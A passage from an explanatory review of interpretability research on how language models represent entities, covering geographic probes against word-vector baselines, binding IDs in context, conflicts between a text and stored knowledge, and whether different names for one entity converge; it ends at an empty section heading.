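Barenholtz built an oracle to find out what Llama-2's extra accuracy consists of. The oracle is given only each place's true country, and it predicts the average coordinates of that country's places in the training set. It reached an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any real probe. A similar oracle for historical figures, given only the century of death, scored 1.00 after rounding. A high $R^2$ on these datasets therefore doesn't require information about where places lie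 within a country or when people died within a century.

The second test ignores the groups and looks only at the order inside them. It subtracts the group's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlates what is left:

$$r_{\text{within}} = \mathrm{corr}\big(\hat y_i - \overline{\hat y}_{g(i)},\;\; y_i - \overline{y}_{g(i)}\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value for item $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction, and $g(i)$ is the item's country or century. The oracle scores zero because it predicts the same value for every member of a group. Within countries, Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, Pythia 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe 0.06 and 0.05. Within centuries, no score was above 0.14.

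Barenholtz concludes that the transformers' advantage lies mostly in coarse sorting, which richer word associations would also improve. This argument is weaker than it seems for dates, because differences between centuries make up 99.6 percent of the variance in year of death. Almost any gain in $R^2$ therefore has to come from distinguishing centuries. Llama-2's typical error on the full test set was 95 years, so it often misses the right century, but it still places people on a rough timeline spanning nearly 2,800 years.

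In a further experiment, Barenholtz removed from the activations for places everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. With the dominant country signal gone, this probe ordered places within countries better than the original had, scoring 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in Llama-2. When he also removed whatever GloVe could predict beyond the country, the scores fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Most of Llama-2's ordering within countries therefore does not come from anything a linear map can find in averaged word vectors. By contrast, the weak ordering of people within centuries mostly disappeared, falling from 0.13 to 0.03.

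### Leaving out whole continents and periods

A probe that reads a real map might work on regions left out of its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country or century at a time, so neighboring ones remained in the training data. Barenholtz held out each of five continents in turn, and then each of five blocks of death years.

Every representation failed on continents. The $R^2$ for Llama-2 was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average position. When the probe was trained without the Americas, its longitudes there were typically off by 152 degrees. The transformers did slightly better on periods, with 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, while all the static vectors scored below zero.

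The failure on continents is weak evidence that the model lacks a map. If activations encode position as a set of waves, as Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts, a probe fitted to four continents will combine the waves in a way that works on those four but can be badly wrong on the fifth, even if the model represents geography perfectly.

### The replies

Defenders of internal maps can point out that transformers do better than static vectors on places. Llama-2 is about three times as precise as the entity vectors there, and it keeps most of its ordering within countries after GloVe's contribution is removed. For year of death, however, the entity vectors and Llama-2-7B do not differ significantly. Llama-2-7B, which dates from 2023, was the largest transformer Barenholtz tested.

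Newer models show finer geographic knowledge in their answers. *GPSBench* (2026) gave 14 models pairs of coordinates and asked what was there. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 96.5 percent of the time, the right province 72.9 percent and the right city 23.0 percent. A model that knew only each country's average position could not name the province so often. Adding noise to the coordinates changed accuracy little, so the models had probably not just memorized strings of digits. Because the benchmark tests only answers, it doesn't directly show how the models' activations are arranged.

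Another reply is that interventions show that the model uses the decoded information. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited activations in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, until a probe decoded a different location. When they moved Tokyo's decoded location toward Buenos Aires in GPT-Neo, a classifier they had trained on the model's last layer gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower scores to Japan, China and South Korea, but its predicted country did not change.

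Chen and colleagues also tested which word GPT-Neo predicts after sentences such as "Paris is located in the country of". Moving each city's activation closer to its true location raised accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, while moving it away cut accuracy to nearly zero. They suggest that the model was already close to its best, which would explain the tiny gain. The large loss is harder to interpret, since moving an activation 80 steps away from the correct answer may take it outside the range of real activations.

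Together with Heinzerling and Inui's edits to birth years, these experiments support the claim that models use some of the information that probes decode, but they don't show that this information forms a map. If Tokyo's activation carried only a strong association with Japan and its neighbors, pushing it toward Buenos Aires would weaken that association and strengthen the one with South America, with the same effect on the scores. The same doubt applies to Gurnee and Tegmark's neurons. When they switched off a second "space neuron" in Llama-2-7B, the ten predictions that worsened most all concerned Europe, which suggests that the neuron represents a region rather than a coordinate.

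Transformers can build and use a map in other settings. An earlier team studied a model trained on Manhattan taxi rides and concluded that such models were far from recovering the street plan. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined a version trained on random walks through the same streets and found a highly faithful map. Interventions showed that the model uses this map to choose legal moves. However, sequences of turns constrain a map far more tightly than ordinary prose about cities does.

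The last reply is that an association structure that puts cities in the right places is itself a representation of space. Heinzerling and Inui write that, for models with no senses, the best one can hope for is that the internal structure matches the real one. By that standard, static embeddings represent geography too, so a successful probe doesn't show anything special about language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *muddles about models* that correlations with the world fall short of a factual, structured representation that can be queried. He cites Ernest Davis's point that longitude in Gurnee and Tegmark's model runs from −180 to 180 degrees without wrapping around. But that scale came from the labels Gurnee and Tegmark gave the probe. When Chen and colleagues instead trained a probe to minimize distance over the globe, it produced a more recognizable world map from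 GPT-Neo's activations. Experiments like these can show how much structure a model has, but not how much the word "representation" requires.

### What would settle it

Barenholtz proposes that researchers report every decoding result next to static embeddings of the same items. They should state how large the model's advantage is and whether the model sorts items into groups more accurately or adds structure that word associations lack. The most informative names would be those that often appear near misleading words, such as a Spanish mission town in California or a modern scholar of ancient Rome. Associations would pull the first toward Spain and the second toward antiquity.

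A better test on current models would check the ordering within countries after removing the entity vectors rather than the GloVe vectors. Barenholtz removed only the averaged word vectors, so richer associations could still explain the ordering that remained.

One way to test unseen regions without penalizing a curved map is to teach a model about new places and check where it represents them. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) did this with invented cities in "Atlantis", using a model whose representations of cities formed a world map. The model placed the new cities correctly on the map when they were part of its original training, but not when it learned about them later through fine-tuning on certain tasks. So even a model with a good map may not use it for what it learns afterward.

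Interventions that move an activation only partway could separate the two accounts most sharply. Researchers could move Tokyo's activation halfway to that of Buenos Aires and ask the model which country the city is in, what time it is there and how far it is from Beijing. If the model holds only associations, the answers should mix Japan with Argentina. On a flat map with longitudes from −180 to 180, the halfway point is in eastern Kenya, and on a globe it is in the Pacific near the equator. If the answers all fit one of these places, the model would be using information that word associations with Japan and Argentina could not supply.

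## The view that entities in a text are tracked by temporary labels

A model can learn about Tokyo or Barack Obama in training, but it has to get its information about a character in a new story, or a colleague whom a user mentions in an email, from the text itself. Even for a famous person, the text may supply most of the relevant information, as in a news report about a speech given that morning.

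*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the example of a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model can recall from training that Thailand's capital is Bangkok, but it has to get the link between Bob and Thailand from the text. Researchers use the term "binding" for the model's record of which attribute belongs to which entity. A list of the names and countries would not show who lives where, because it would be the same if Alice and Bob swapped countries.

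On this view, the model attaches a temporary label to each entity and a matching label to that entity's attributes, and answers questions by matching labels. A label only marks an entity as, for example, the first person in the text, and carries no information about who that person is.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt call these labels binding IDs. Their mechanism has four steps:

1. The model gives each pair of entity and attribute a label that depends on the pair's place in the order, not on the particular name or country.
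2. It adds a vector for that label to the activation at the name.
3. It adds a matching vector to the activation at the country.
4. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches Bob's.

If $e$ is the entity, $a$ the attribute and $k$ the label, the activations at the two words are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f$ stands for the word's own content and $b$ for the label. Names and attributes have separate label vectors, $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$, which work as a matched pair.

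Feng and Steinhardt tested two predictions of the mechanism in LLaMA-30B, one of which they call factorizability. If the activation at "France" contains only the country and its label, then replacing it with the activation at the same place in another text, such as one about Peru, should make the model answer as though Alice lived in Lima. It did, and replacing the activations at names also had the predicted effect. When the researchers replaced the activations for both Alice and France, the model gave the new country's capital for the new name, and its answers about Alice became close to random guesses.

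The other prediction, position independence, is that the model finds attributes by their labels and not by their positions in the text. LLaMA models apply position information inside each attention step and do not store it in the residual stream, so researchers can change where an activation appears to be without changing the activation. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two names until they had traded places. If binding depended entirely on position, the answers should have switched, but they barely changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, because the model slightly favored whichever country appeared later, regardless of whom the question was about.

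### A label swap by hand

The equations also imply that exchanging the labels should exchange the answers. Suppose that activations have only four numbers, with the word in the first two and the label in the last two. France is (3, 0) and Thailand is (0, 3). The label for the first pair is (1, 0) and the label for the second is (0, 1). The activations are then

- France: (3, 0, 1, 0)
- Thailand: (0, 3, 0, 1)

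Alice carries the label (1, 0) and Bob carries (0, 1).

Nobody can read the labels off directly, but averaging reveals the difference between them. Over many texts that mention the two countries equally often in either order, the average activation is (1.5, 1.5, 1, 0) at the country that comes first and (1.5, 1.5, 0, 1) at the one that comes second. The countries cancel when one average is subtracted from the other, which leaves

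$$\Delta = (0, 0, -1, 1)$$

Adding $\Delta$ to the activation at "France" gives (3, 0, 0, 1), and subtracting it from the activation at "Thailand" gives (0, 3, 1, 0). To answer a question about Alice, the model looks for the label (1, 0), whose dot product is now 0 with France's label and 1 with Thailand's. The answer therefore becomes Bangkok, although the text still places Alice in France. Swapping the names' labels too gives Alice (0, 1), which matches France's new label, so the answer returns to Paris.

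In a real model, the word and the label are spread over the same thousands of dimensions. Feng and Steinhardt estimated $\Delta$ from 500 sample texts and made the same swaps in LLaMA-30B. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that the original text supports.

| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0.00 | 0.03 |
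| Swap the names' labels | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same size to both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The double swap is the most convincing result. Either swap alone might have changed the answers just by damaging the activations, but damaging them again would not restore the right answers.

The labels also worked across different kinds of text. Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels from texts about three people and their countries, then inserted label differences that they had estimated from other kinds of text. Accuracy was 0.80 with labels from sentences about favorite foods and 0.71 with labels from sentences about colored shapes, compared with 0.88 with labels from the original task and 0.31 with random vectors. Blends of two labels often worked as new labels, but the model could not tell the pairs apart when two labels were too close together.

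Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, but not in every task. In a multiple-choice task, an instruction-tuned model stored each option's letter and text together at the end of the option, without a binding ID to link them.

### Position, and where it fails

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the attention heads that do the matching. Each prompt described seven lettered boxes with one object in each, and the model had to say what one box contained. Llama-7B was right 66 percent of the time, while guessing among the objects would be right 14 percent of the time. When all but 72 heads were fixed at their average output, the model was still right 66 percent of the time.

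Some of the heads collect information at the box's earlier mention. Others use it at the box's letter in the question to determine the right object's position in the list. Further heads pass this position to the end of the prompt, where the last group retrieves the object.

To check whether the heads pass on a position rather than a letter or an object, the researchers copied the heads' outputs from one prompt to another. In a shortened example, the first prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. The copied outputs come from a second prompt with three other boxes, where the question is about the last one. If the heads pass on a position, the model should now answer "cross", the last object in the first prompt. Most of the heads in the middle stages passed this test.

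This is compatible with position independence because "position" means different things in the two experiments. Feng and Steinhardt changed the activations' apparent positions after the model had assigned the labels. The labels follow the order of mention, so an activation can keep the label "third" after its apparent position changes.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, distinguished the label from the thing it leads to. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. For one test on Llama-3-70B, they wrote a second story with the characters in reverse order and different drinks. They then took the activation at the end of its prompt and inserted it into the first story's run. When they did this at layers 34 to 52, the answer changed from coffee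 to beer, which was wrong for both stories. The inserted activation apparently held a pointer to a position in the list, and the model used it to retrieve the drink at that position in the first story. After layer 56, the same replacement changed the answer to tea, the drink from the second story.

Order of mention works well for two or three entities and badly for long lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 pairs in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The researchers propose that models combine three ways of finding the answer, and designed prompts in which each way leads to a different word. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In another, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied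 the activation at the end of the second prompt into the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer.

- If the activation holds a position (the second pair), the model should answer "jam".
- If it holds the word in the question (Ann), which they call the lexical mechanism, the model should answer "ale".
- If it holds a direct pointer to the answer (pie), which they call the reflexive mechanism, the model should answer "pie".

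In Gemma-2-2B, position almost completely determined the answer for pairs at the beginning and end of a 20-pair list. For pairs in the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers, and many of the others came from neighboring pairs. The model relied more on the other two mechanisms there. Which one it uses depends on word order, because the model cannot attend to later words. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "tea" can include information about "Tim", but not the reverse. The lexical mechanism can therefore answer what Tim loves, but the model needs a direct pointer to find who loves tea.

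Direct pointers are hard to tell apart from the answer itself, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt to make its answer "cod", which does not occur in the first. Copying the activation at the layer where the pointer should be did not make the model output "cod", since the first prompt had no "cod" for the pointer to refer to. Copying the activation one layer later did make the model output "cod".

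They then fitted a formula for how strongly the model favors the answer from pair $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the pairs that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The positional term is a bell curve, wide in the middle of the list and narrow near the end, while the other two each favor exactly one pair. The formula scored 0.95 for similarity to Gemma's answers, where 1 means identical predictions. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating every pair as equally likely. The 0.95 is for averages over 150 interventions per combination of pairs, so it would probably be lower for single prompts.

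With up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the pairs, the lexical mechanism weakened and positional information became less precise, especially in the first half of the text. If the same happens in ordinary documents, a model reading a long report that mentions many people is most likely to confuse the ones in the middle.

Other studies describe in more detail what the labels encode. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found separate components for order and for words in both the queries and the keys that attention compares. An entity in a real text usually has several attributes, such as an employer and a home town. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3-8B, the activation at an attribute encodes the numbers of both the entity and the relation, so the attributes form a grid with a row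 for each entity and a column for each relation. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) proposes a further index for the setting in which an attribute holds, which would distinguish what is true in a story from what a character believes.

### How the labels emerge in training

Language models develop binding IDs during training. To find out what makes them appear, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on five-word sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct answer is "tall". The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens instead of words, and the pairings changed from one sequence to the next, so a network could not succeed by learning that Bob is tall.

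They estimated the labels by averaging the activation at the last word, separately for questions about the first pair and about the second. Then they swapped the labels in tests on words they had not used for the estimate. A network that uses binding IDs should now give the other entity's attribute. The networks did so in every case when the training data were most varied, but in only 23 percent of cases when the vocabulary had five words, and in 44 percent when each word appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute. In ordinary text, a word can play both roles, as when France is an attribute of Alice in one sentence and an entity with a capital in the next.

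The design of the network mattered much less, and even a network without attention reached 100 percent. Li and Webb conclude that varied data, not the transformer architecture, produces the labels. However, the evidence covers only two pairs per sequence, where a label only marks a pair as "first" or "second". Architecture may matter more for the long lists in which Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw tracking by position fail.

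In a related task on abstract patterns, large networks with small vocabularies first reached high accuracy by using word statistics and developed a symbolic method only much later in training. A model's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it uses labels.

### Two characters on one token

The mechanisms described so far need each activation to hold one entity at a time. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether a single token can carry information about several. They wrote 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters in turn, in four sentences each. Each description implies one of 15 traits, such as brave, patient or organized, without naming it. A calm character, for example, collects smooth river stones and watches raindrops run down windows. They recorded Qwen3-32B's activation at the period ending each sentence, in layer 45 of 64.

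An ordinary probe would look for a trait along one direction wherever it appears. But the model might represent "this character is calm" and "the previous character was calm" in different ways. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore built a multi-slot probe, which contains several linear classifiers, called slots, and a router for each character that chooses among them. For character $e$ and the activation $h_t$ at token $t$, it computes

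$$\alpha_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}(R_e^\top h_t), \qquad z_{k,t} = W_k^\top h_t, \qquad p_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, z_{k,t}\Big)$$

Each slot $k$ has its own weights $W_k$ and scores every trait. The router $R_e$ sets how much each slot counts toward the prediction for character $e$, and $p_{e,t}$ is the resulting probability of each trait. At every period, the probe has to predict the traits of all the characters so far, without supervision on which slot to use for what.

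With one slot, the probe was right 30 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. A second slot raised this to 47 percent, and four slots raised it to 56 percent. Accuracy varied by character. The probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well. It did much worse on characters further back, except for the first in the list, whose trait remained readable deep into the text.

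The routers learned to use one slot for the character the text was describing and another for the character described just before. The weights of these current-entity and prior-entity slots had a correlation of only .11, so the model represents "calm" in nearly unrelated directions depending on whether it describes the current character or the previous one. The pattern of similarities among the 15 traits also differed between the slots, with a correlation of .34. Both slots also appeared in conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The model handled the user's and the assistant's descriptions of themselves in the same way as descriptions of other characters.

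Bogdan and Lindsey then tested whether the model uses its copy of the previous character's trait. They gave Qwen3-32B short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and altered the trace of Alice in the activations at Bob's words, running 200 trials for each kind of question.

| Question to the model | Does the trace of Alice at Bob's words affect the answer? |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Yes |
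| Do any neighboring characters have opposite traits? | Yes |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | No |
| What is the tall character's name? | No |

To test how the model answers whether anyone is tall, the researchers took a list in which Alice is funny and nobody is tall, and inserted activations from a list in which Alice is tall. Inserting them at Alice's own words pushed the model toward "yes". Inserting them at Bob's words had almost no effect, even though the probe had shown that a previous character's trait is readable from such positions. The method can work at Bob's words, because the same kind of replacement there did change the answer to who came after Alice. The prior-entity slot therefore holds information that a probe can decode but that the model uses only for some purposes.

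The slots can mislead anyone studying how a model treats a particular politician, because a feature active at one senator's name may represent the senator mentioned just before. Bogdan and Lindsey note that the usual way of labeling SAE features, which relies on the text around the strongest activations, could mislabel such features.

### Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food

Some sentences seem to force a model to store two bindings on one word. In "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", "food" is the object of both verbs, and the words about Alice and Bob all come before it. Bogdan and Lindsey followed such sentences with ones that swapped the roles, so that Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks, and had models complete a statement such as "Bob is the one who prepares". They ran 400 prompts on each model, and the models had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

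Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance. Several larger 2025 models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.7, often gave the wrong answer, as did Llama-3.3-70B from 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also struggled. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, succeeded most consistently. Scores of up to 75 percent aren't evidence of success, because a model could reach 75 percent by storing one binding per object and guessing the other.

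Most models were nearly perfect when four separate sentences gave the same information. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name can carry its own binding. Bogdan and Lindsey take these results as evidence that the difficulty lies in storing two bindings on one word. But the test sentences are also less common than the controls, so unfamiliar grammar may be part of the difficulty. Either way, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeed on the test sentences, so the difficulty isn't inherent in large language models. Bogdan and Lindsey don't know how those models do it. The models may store each subject and verb as one combined direction, keep the pairs in separate slots, or spread them over neighboring tokens such as "food" and the period after it.

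### When the text contradicts what the model knows

These binding experiments use people identified only by first names, such as Alice and Bob, so the model has no facts about them to recall. When a text names a famous person, the model also has facts from training, which the text may contradict.

The closest test on real people comes from Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*. They gave 31 models a false statement followed by a question on the same point, such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then a question about Poland's capital. One of their six sets of facts covers the sports of 532 athletes. Averaged over all the models, the answer matched the real fact this often:

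| Fact | Share of answers that followed the model's stored knowledge |
|---|---|
| Official language of a country | 58% |
| Capital of a country | 30% |
| Athlete's sport | 22% |
| Author of a book | 18% |
| Headquarters of a company | 7% |
| Founder of a company | 7% |

A single false sentence about an athlete usually keeps a model from naming the athlete's true sport. Some of the low figures reflect a lack of stored knowledge, however, because the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any of the books even without a false statement. Larger models relied on stored knowledge more often, and for athletes the correlation between this reliance and model size was 0.80.

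An earlier study on capitals found that stored facts about famous entities are harder to override. Fouilhé and colleagues checked this for countries but not for people. In 17 of the 31 models, the model gave the real capital clearly more often for countries that people write about more, but Qwen3-32B, the largest model, showed no such effect. They suggest that a model with enough training data may store even rare entities firmly, or that their estimate of how often a country appears in the training text was off.

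Small changes in the prompt often mattered more than the entity. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with "Of course, the capital of" followed by the country's name changed the share of stored answers by 95 percentage points. A fluent passage supporting the false claim made all 31 models more likely to follow the text, typically by 19 points. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), which introduced these sets of facts, reports that models almost always give the text's answer when given such passages.

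When GPT-J repeated a false claim from its prompt about a country's capital, Hernandez and colleagues could often still recover the true capital from the model's activations. An auditor who probes the activation at a politician's name may therefore find a fact from training that the model is about to contradict, or a claim from the prompt that the model would never make by itself. None of these studies swapped the binding labels of a famous person and a stranger. If the labels work the same way for both, the swap should move only the text's claims about each of them.

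Stored knowledge also affects how well models read texts that don't contradict it. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made versions of each text that kept its structure but replaced the real people, companies, places, numbers and dates with invented ones. All nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on the invented versions of questions that required reasoning and whose answers depended on the replaced details. If the models relied only on labels and the text, the names shouldn't matter. The largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 percentage points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on questions that called for inference.

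When the models made these mistakes, they rarely gave the real-world answer. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiar entities make a text easier to reason about, but not by letting the model recall the answer.

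## Whether different names lead to one representation

In the binding experiments, each character has one name. Real people, agencies and states usually have several, and many names refer to more than one thing. "Georgia", for example, is the name of both a country and an American state.

If Barack Obama has his own neuron, it should respond to every name for him and not to Michelle Obama. If a model builds its representation of him over many layers, the representations of his different names should start far apart and converge in later layers. If much of what probes decode is word association, names that appear in different kinds of text should have partly separate representations even when they refer to the same person. Auditors need to know which of these happens because, when they search a model for special treatment of a politician, they usually start from one spelling of one name.

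### Grouping mentions by entity

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, ran about 160,000 sentences that mention 7,877 entities through five models. When a model processes a name, it cannot use the words that come after it. They therefore fed in every sentence twice and saved the activation at the last token of the name's second appearance, by which point the model had read the whole sentence.

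They then averaged the activations of all mentions of an entity to get its center, and assigned each mention to the nearest center. The mentions nearest to the center of entity $e$ form its cluster. The mentions that really refer to $e$ form its class. If $\hat e$ is the entity that most mentions in the cluster refer to, then

$$\text{purity}(e) = \frac{|\text{Cluster}(e) \cap \text{Class}(\hat e)|}{|\text{Cluster}(e)|}, \qquad \text{inverse purity}(e) = \frac{|\text{Cluster}(e) \cap \text{Class}(e)|}{|\text{Class}(e)|}$$

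Suppose there are three mentions of Barack Obama and three of Michelle Obama, and one of hers is nearer to his center. His cluster then has four mentions, three of them correct, so mixing the two people lowers its purity to 3/4. Its inverse purity is 1 because it contains all three of his mentions. Her cluster has a purity of 1 because both of its mentions are correct, but her three mentions are split across two clusters, which lowers its inverse purity to 2/3. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of purity and inverse purity, is 0.86 for him and 0.80 for her.

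The measure is unreliable in high dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, random vectors scored 0.99, higher than any of the models. The team therefore reduced every activation to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the dimensions that best separate labeled groups. Random vectors then scored 0.01 over the whole dataset and Llama-2 7B scored 0.91.

Most names are easy, so the researchers also graded them by difficulty in two ways. A name is ambiguous if its mentions are spread over several entities, and the researchers measured this spread by entropy. "Ohio" meant the state 198 times and the river 12 times, so it is barely ambiguous. "Oxford" meant the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency 6 times each. An entity is variable if its names look different from one another. To measure this, the researchers counted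 the single-character edits needed to turn one name into the other and divided by the length of the longer name. "Emmy" and "Emmys" are one edit apart and the longer name has five characters, so they score 0.2.

The table gives the area under the curve of F1 against difficulty, which is roughly an average over easy and hard names.

| Representation | Ambiguous names, best layer | Varied names, best layer | Varied names, last layer |
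|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| FastText (static vectors) | 0.35 | 0.61 | |
| Random vectors | 0.67 | 0.00 | |

The models do well on both problems, though their scores of 0.8 to 0.9 on ambiguous names are less impressive than they look. FastText scores 0.35 there, but random vectors reach 0.67 because every occurrence of a name gets its own vector, which separates the two Georgias by accident. On varied names, GPT-2 barely beats the static vectors.

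Every model's F1 dropped noticeably when an entity's names were very dissimilar, differing by more than 0.8 on the edit measure. For example, Llama-2 7B's F1 was only 0.5 for the Basque basketball team Saski Baskonia, which also appears as "Taugrés".

### Where in the model the names converge

In Llama-2 7B, the representations of the two Georgias are mixed at layer 0 and form separate groups by layer 8. Over the same layers, the score for varied names rises from 0.29 to 0.82. Overall scores peak about a fifth of the way through the models, which fits the assembly view.

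After the peak, the models keep different entities with the same name apart up to the last layer, but in the four larger models the representations of one entity's different names become less similar again. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word interferes. Feeding in each sentence twice may exaggerate the effect, because the second time the model can predict the next word by copying it, and that word differs from sentence to sentence. Still, the early and middle layers are probably the best place to look for one representation behind several names.

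The experiment doesn't rule out the word-association view. Sentences about "Taugrés" and about "Saski Baskonia" will both mention basketball, and a transformer's activation at the name carries some of that context. FastText's static vectors are the same in every sentence, so a fairer baseline would average the name's vector with those of the surrounding words.

The team also tested whether the model can use the activations to tell entities apart. They inserted a name's activation at the "X" in the question "Does X refer to A or B?", where the wrong option was the entity with the most similar activation, such as Nissan for Tesla. Llama-2 13B was right up to 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. How cleanly an entity's activations clustered was apparently a weak guide to whether the model could identify it, with a correlation of 0.18 between cluster quality and accuracy.

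### Answers that change with the name

If two names lead to the same representation, a model should give the same answer under either one. Sakata and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 7B with prompts such as "[X] was founded in". For 20 organizations that each had similar names, the model gave its most common answer for 71 percent of an organization's names on average, compared with 39 percent for 20 organizations that each had very different names. Differing answers were often close, such as 1847 for "Holy Cross Brothers" and 1845 for "Brothers of Holy Cross".

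*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. Wikipedia redirects readers from alternative titles to the main article, and editors label many of these redirects by type. The researchers used these labels to build RedirectQA, a set of questions about 14,672 facts in which only the subject's name changes. The 15,888 alternative names fall into three groups: other names and abbreviations, spelling variants, and common errors.

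Some of the answers from Pythia-12B show what can happen:

| Name in the question | Question | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Guetta | Occupation | DJ | Yes |
| Jack Back (Guetta's pseudonym) | Occupation | actor | No |
| J. M. Coetzee | City of birth | Cape Town | Yes |
| J M Coetzee | City of birth | Cape Town | Yes |
| José García Castro | Sport | baseball | No |
| Pepillo II (the same man) | Sport | soccer | Yes |

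The last pair shows that the title of the Wikipedia article isn't always the best route to a fact.

In a preliminary test on an older dataset, changing the name switched 23.7 percent of Pythia-12B's answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That figure understates the problem because the model was wrong under both names in almost half of the 14,489 pairs. Of the 7,106 questions it answered correctly under the main title, it got about 40 percent wrong under the alternative name.

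On RedirectQA, all 13 models changed some answers when an entity's name changed, including GPT-4o-mini, the one commercial model. Spelling variants, such as missing accents and changed punctuation, caused the fewest changes. Other names and abbreviations caused the most, and typical errors fell in between. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard, while longer versions of a name were easier, perhaps because they contain more clues. Larger models in a family tended to be more consistent. The strongest models in the test date from 2024 and 2025, so today's best models probably change their answers less often.

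These failures could mean that a model stores facts separately for each name. Nishida and colleagues tested this idea on the models whose training text is public. They used a program that links names in text to Wikipedia articles to count how often each name occurred and how often the entity it refers to was mentioned under any name. If a model stored facts separately for each name, only the count for the name in the question should matter.

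An entity's total count and the count for the name itself rise and fall together, so the researchers computed partial correlations, which measure how strongly one count is related to accuracy after removing whatever the other explains. In Pythia-12B, the total count had a partial correlation of about 0.15 with accuracy, both for main titles and for alternative names. The count for the name itself had a partial correlation of about 0.06 for alternative names and none for main titles. All ten models in this analysis showed some benefit from the total count. In the largest, OLMo 2 32B, the count for the name had a higher partial correlation than the total count when the question used an alternative name (0.11 against 0.07).

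Nishida and colleagues conclude that models store facts neither separately for each name nor in a form equally accessible from every name. The correlations are small, and a person's total count could predict accuracy partly because it measures how much people write about him, and not because the model merges his names. An article usually gives a person's full name once and then repeats the surname many times. Each "Obama" in an article about Barack Obama therefore adds to his total count and is also a sign of more text from which a model could learn facts about "Barack Obama".

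A model may also answer correctly under two names without being able to identify them as names for the same thing. The team asked Pythia-12B questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?", along with versions that gave false matches. It answered correctly for 33 percent of the true matches and 71 percent of the false ones, an average of 52 percent, which is barely better than guessing. Pythia-12B was not trained to follow instructions, so a newer model would probably do better.

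### Whether entity cells survive a change of name

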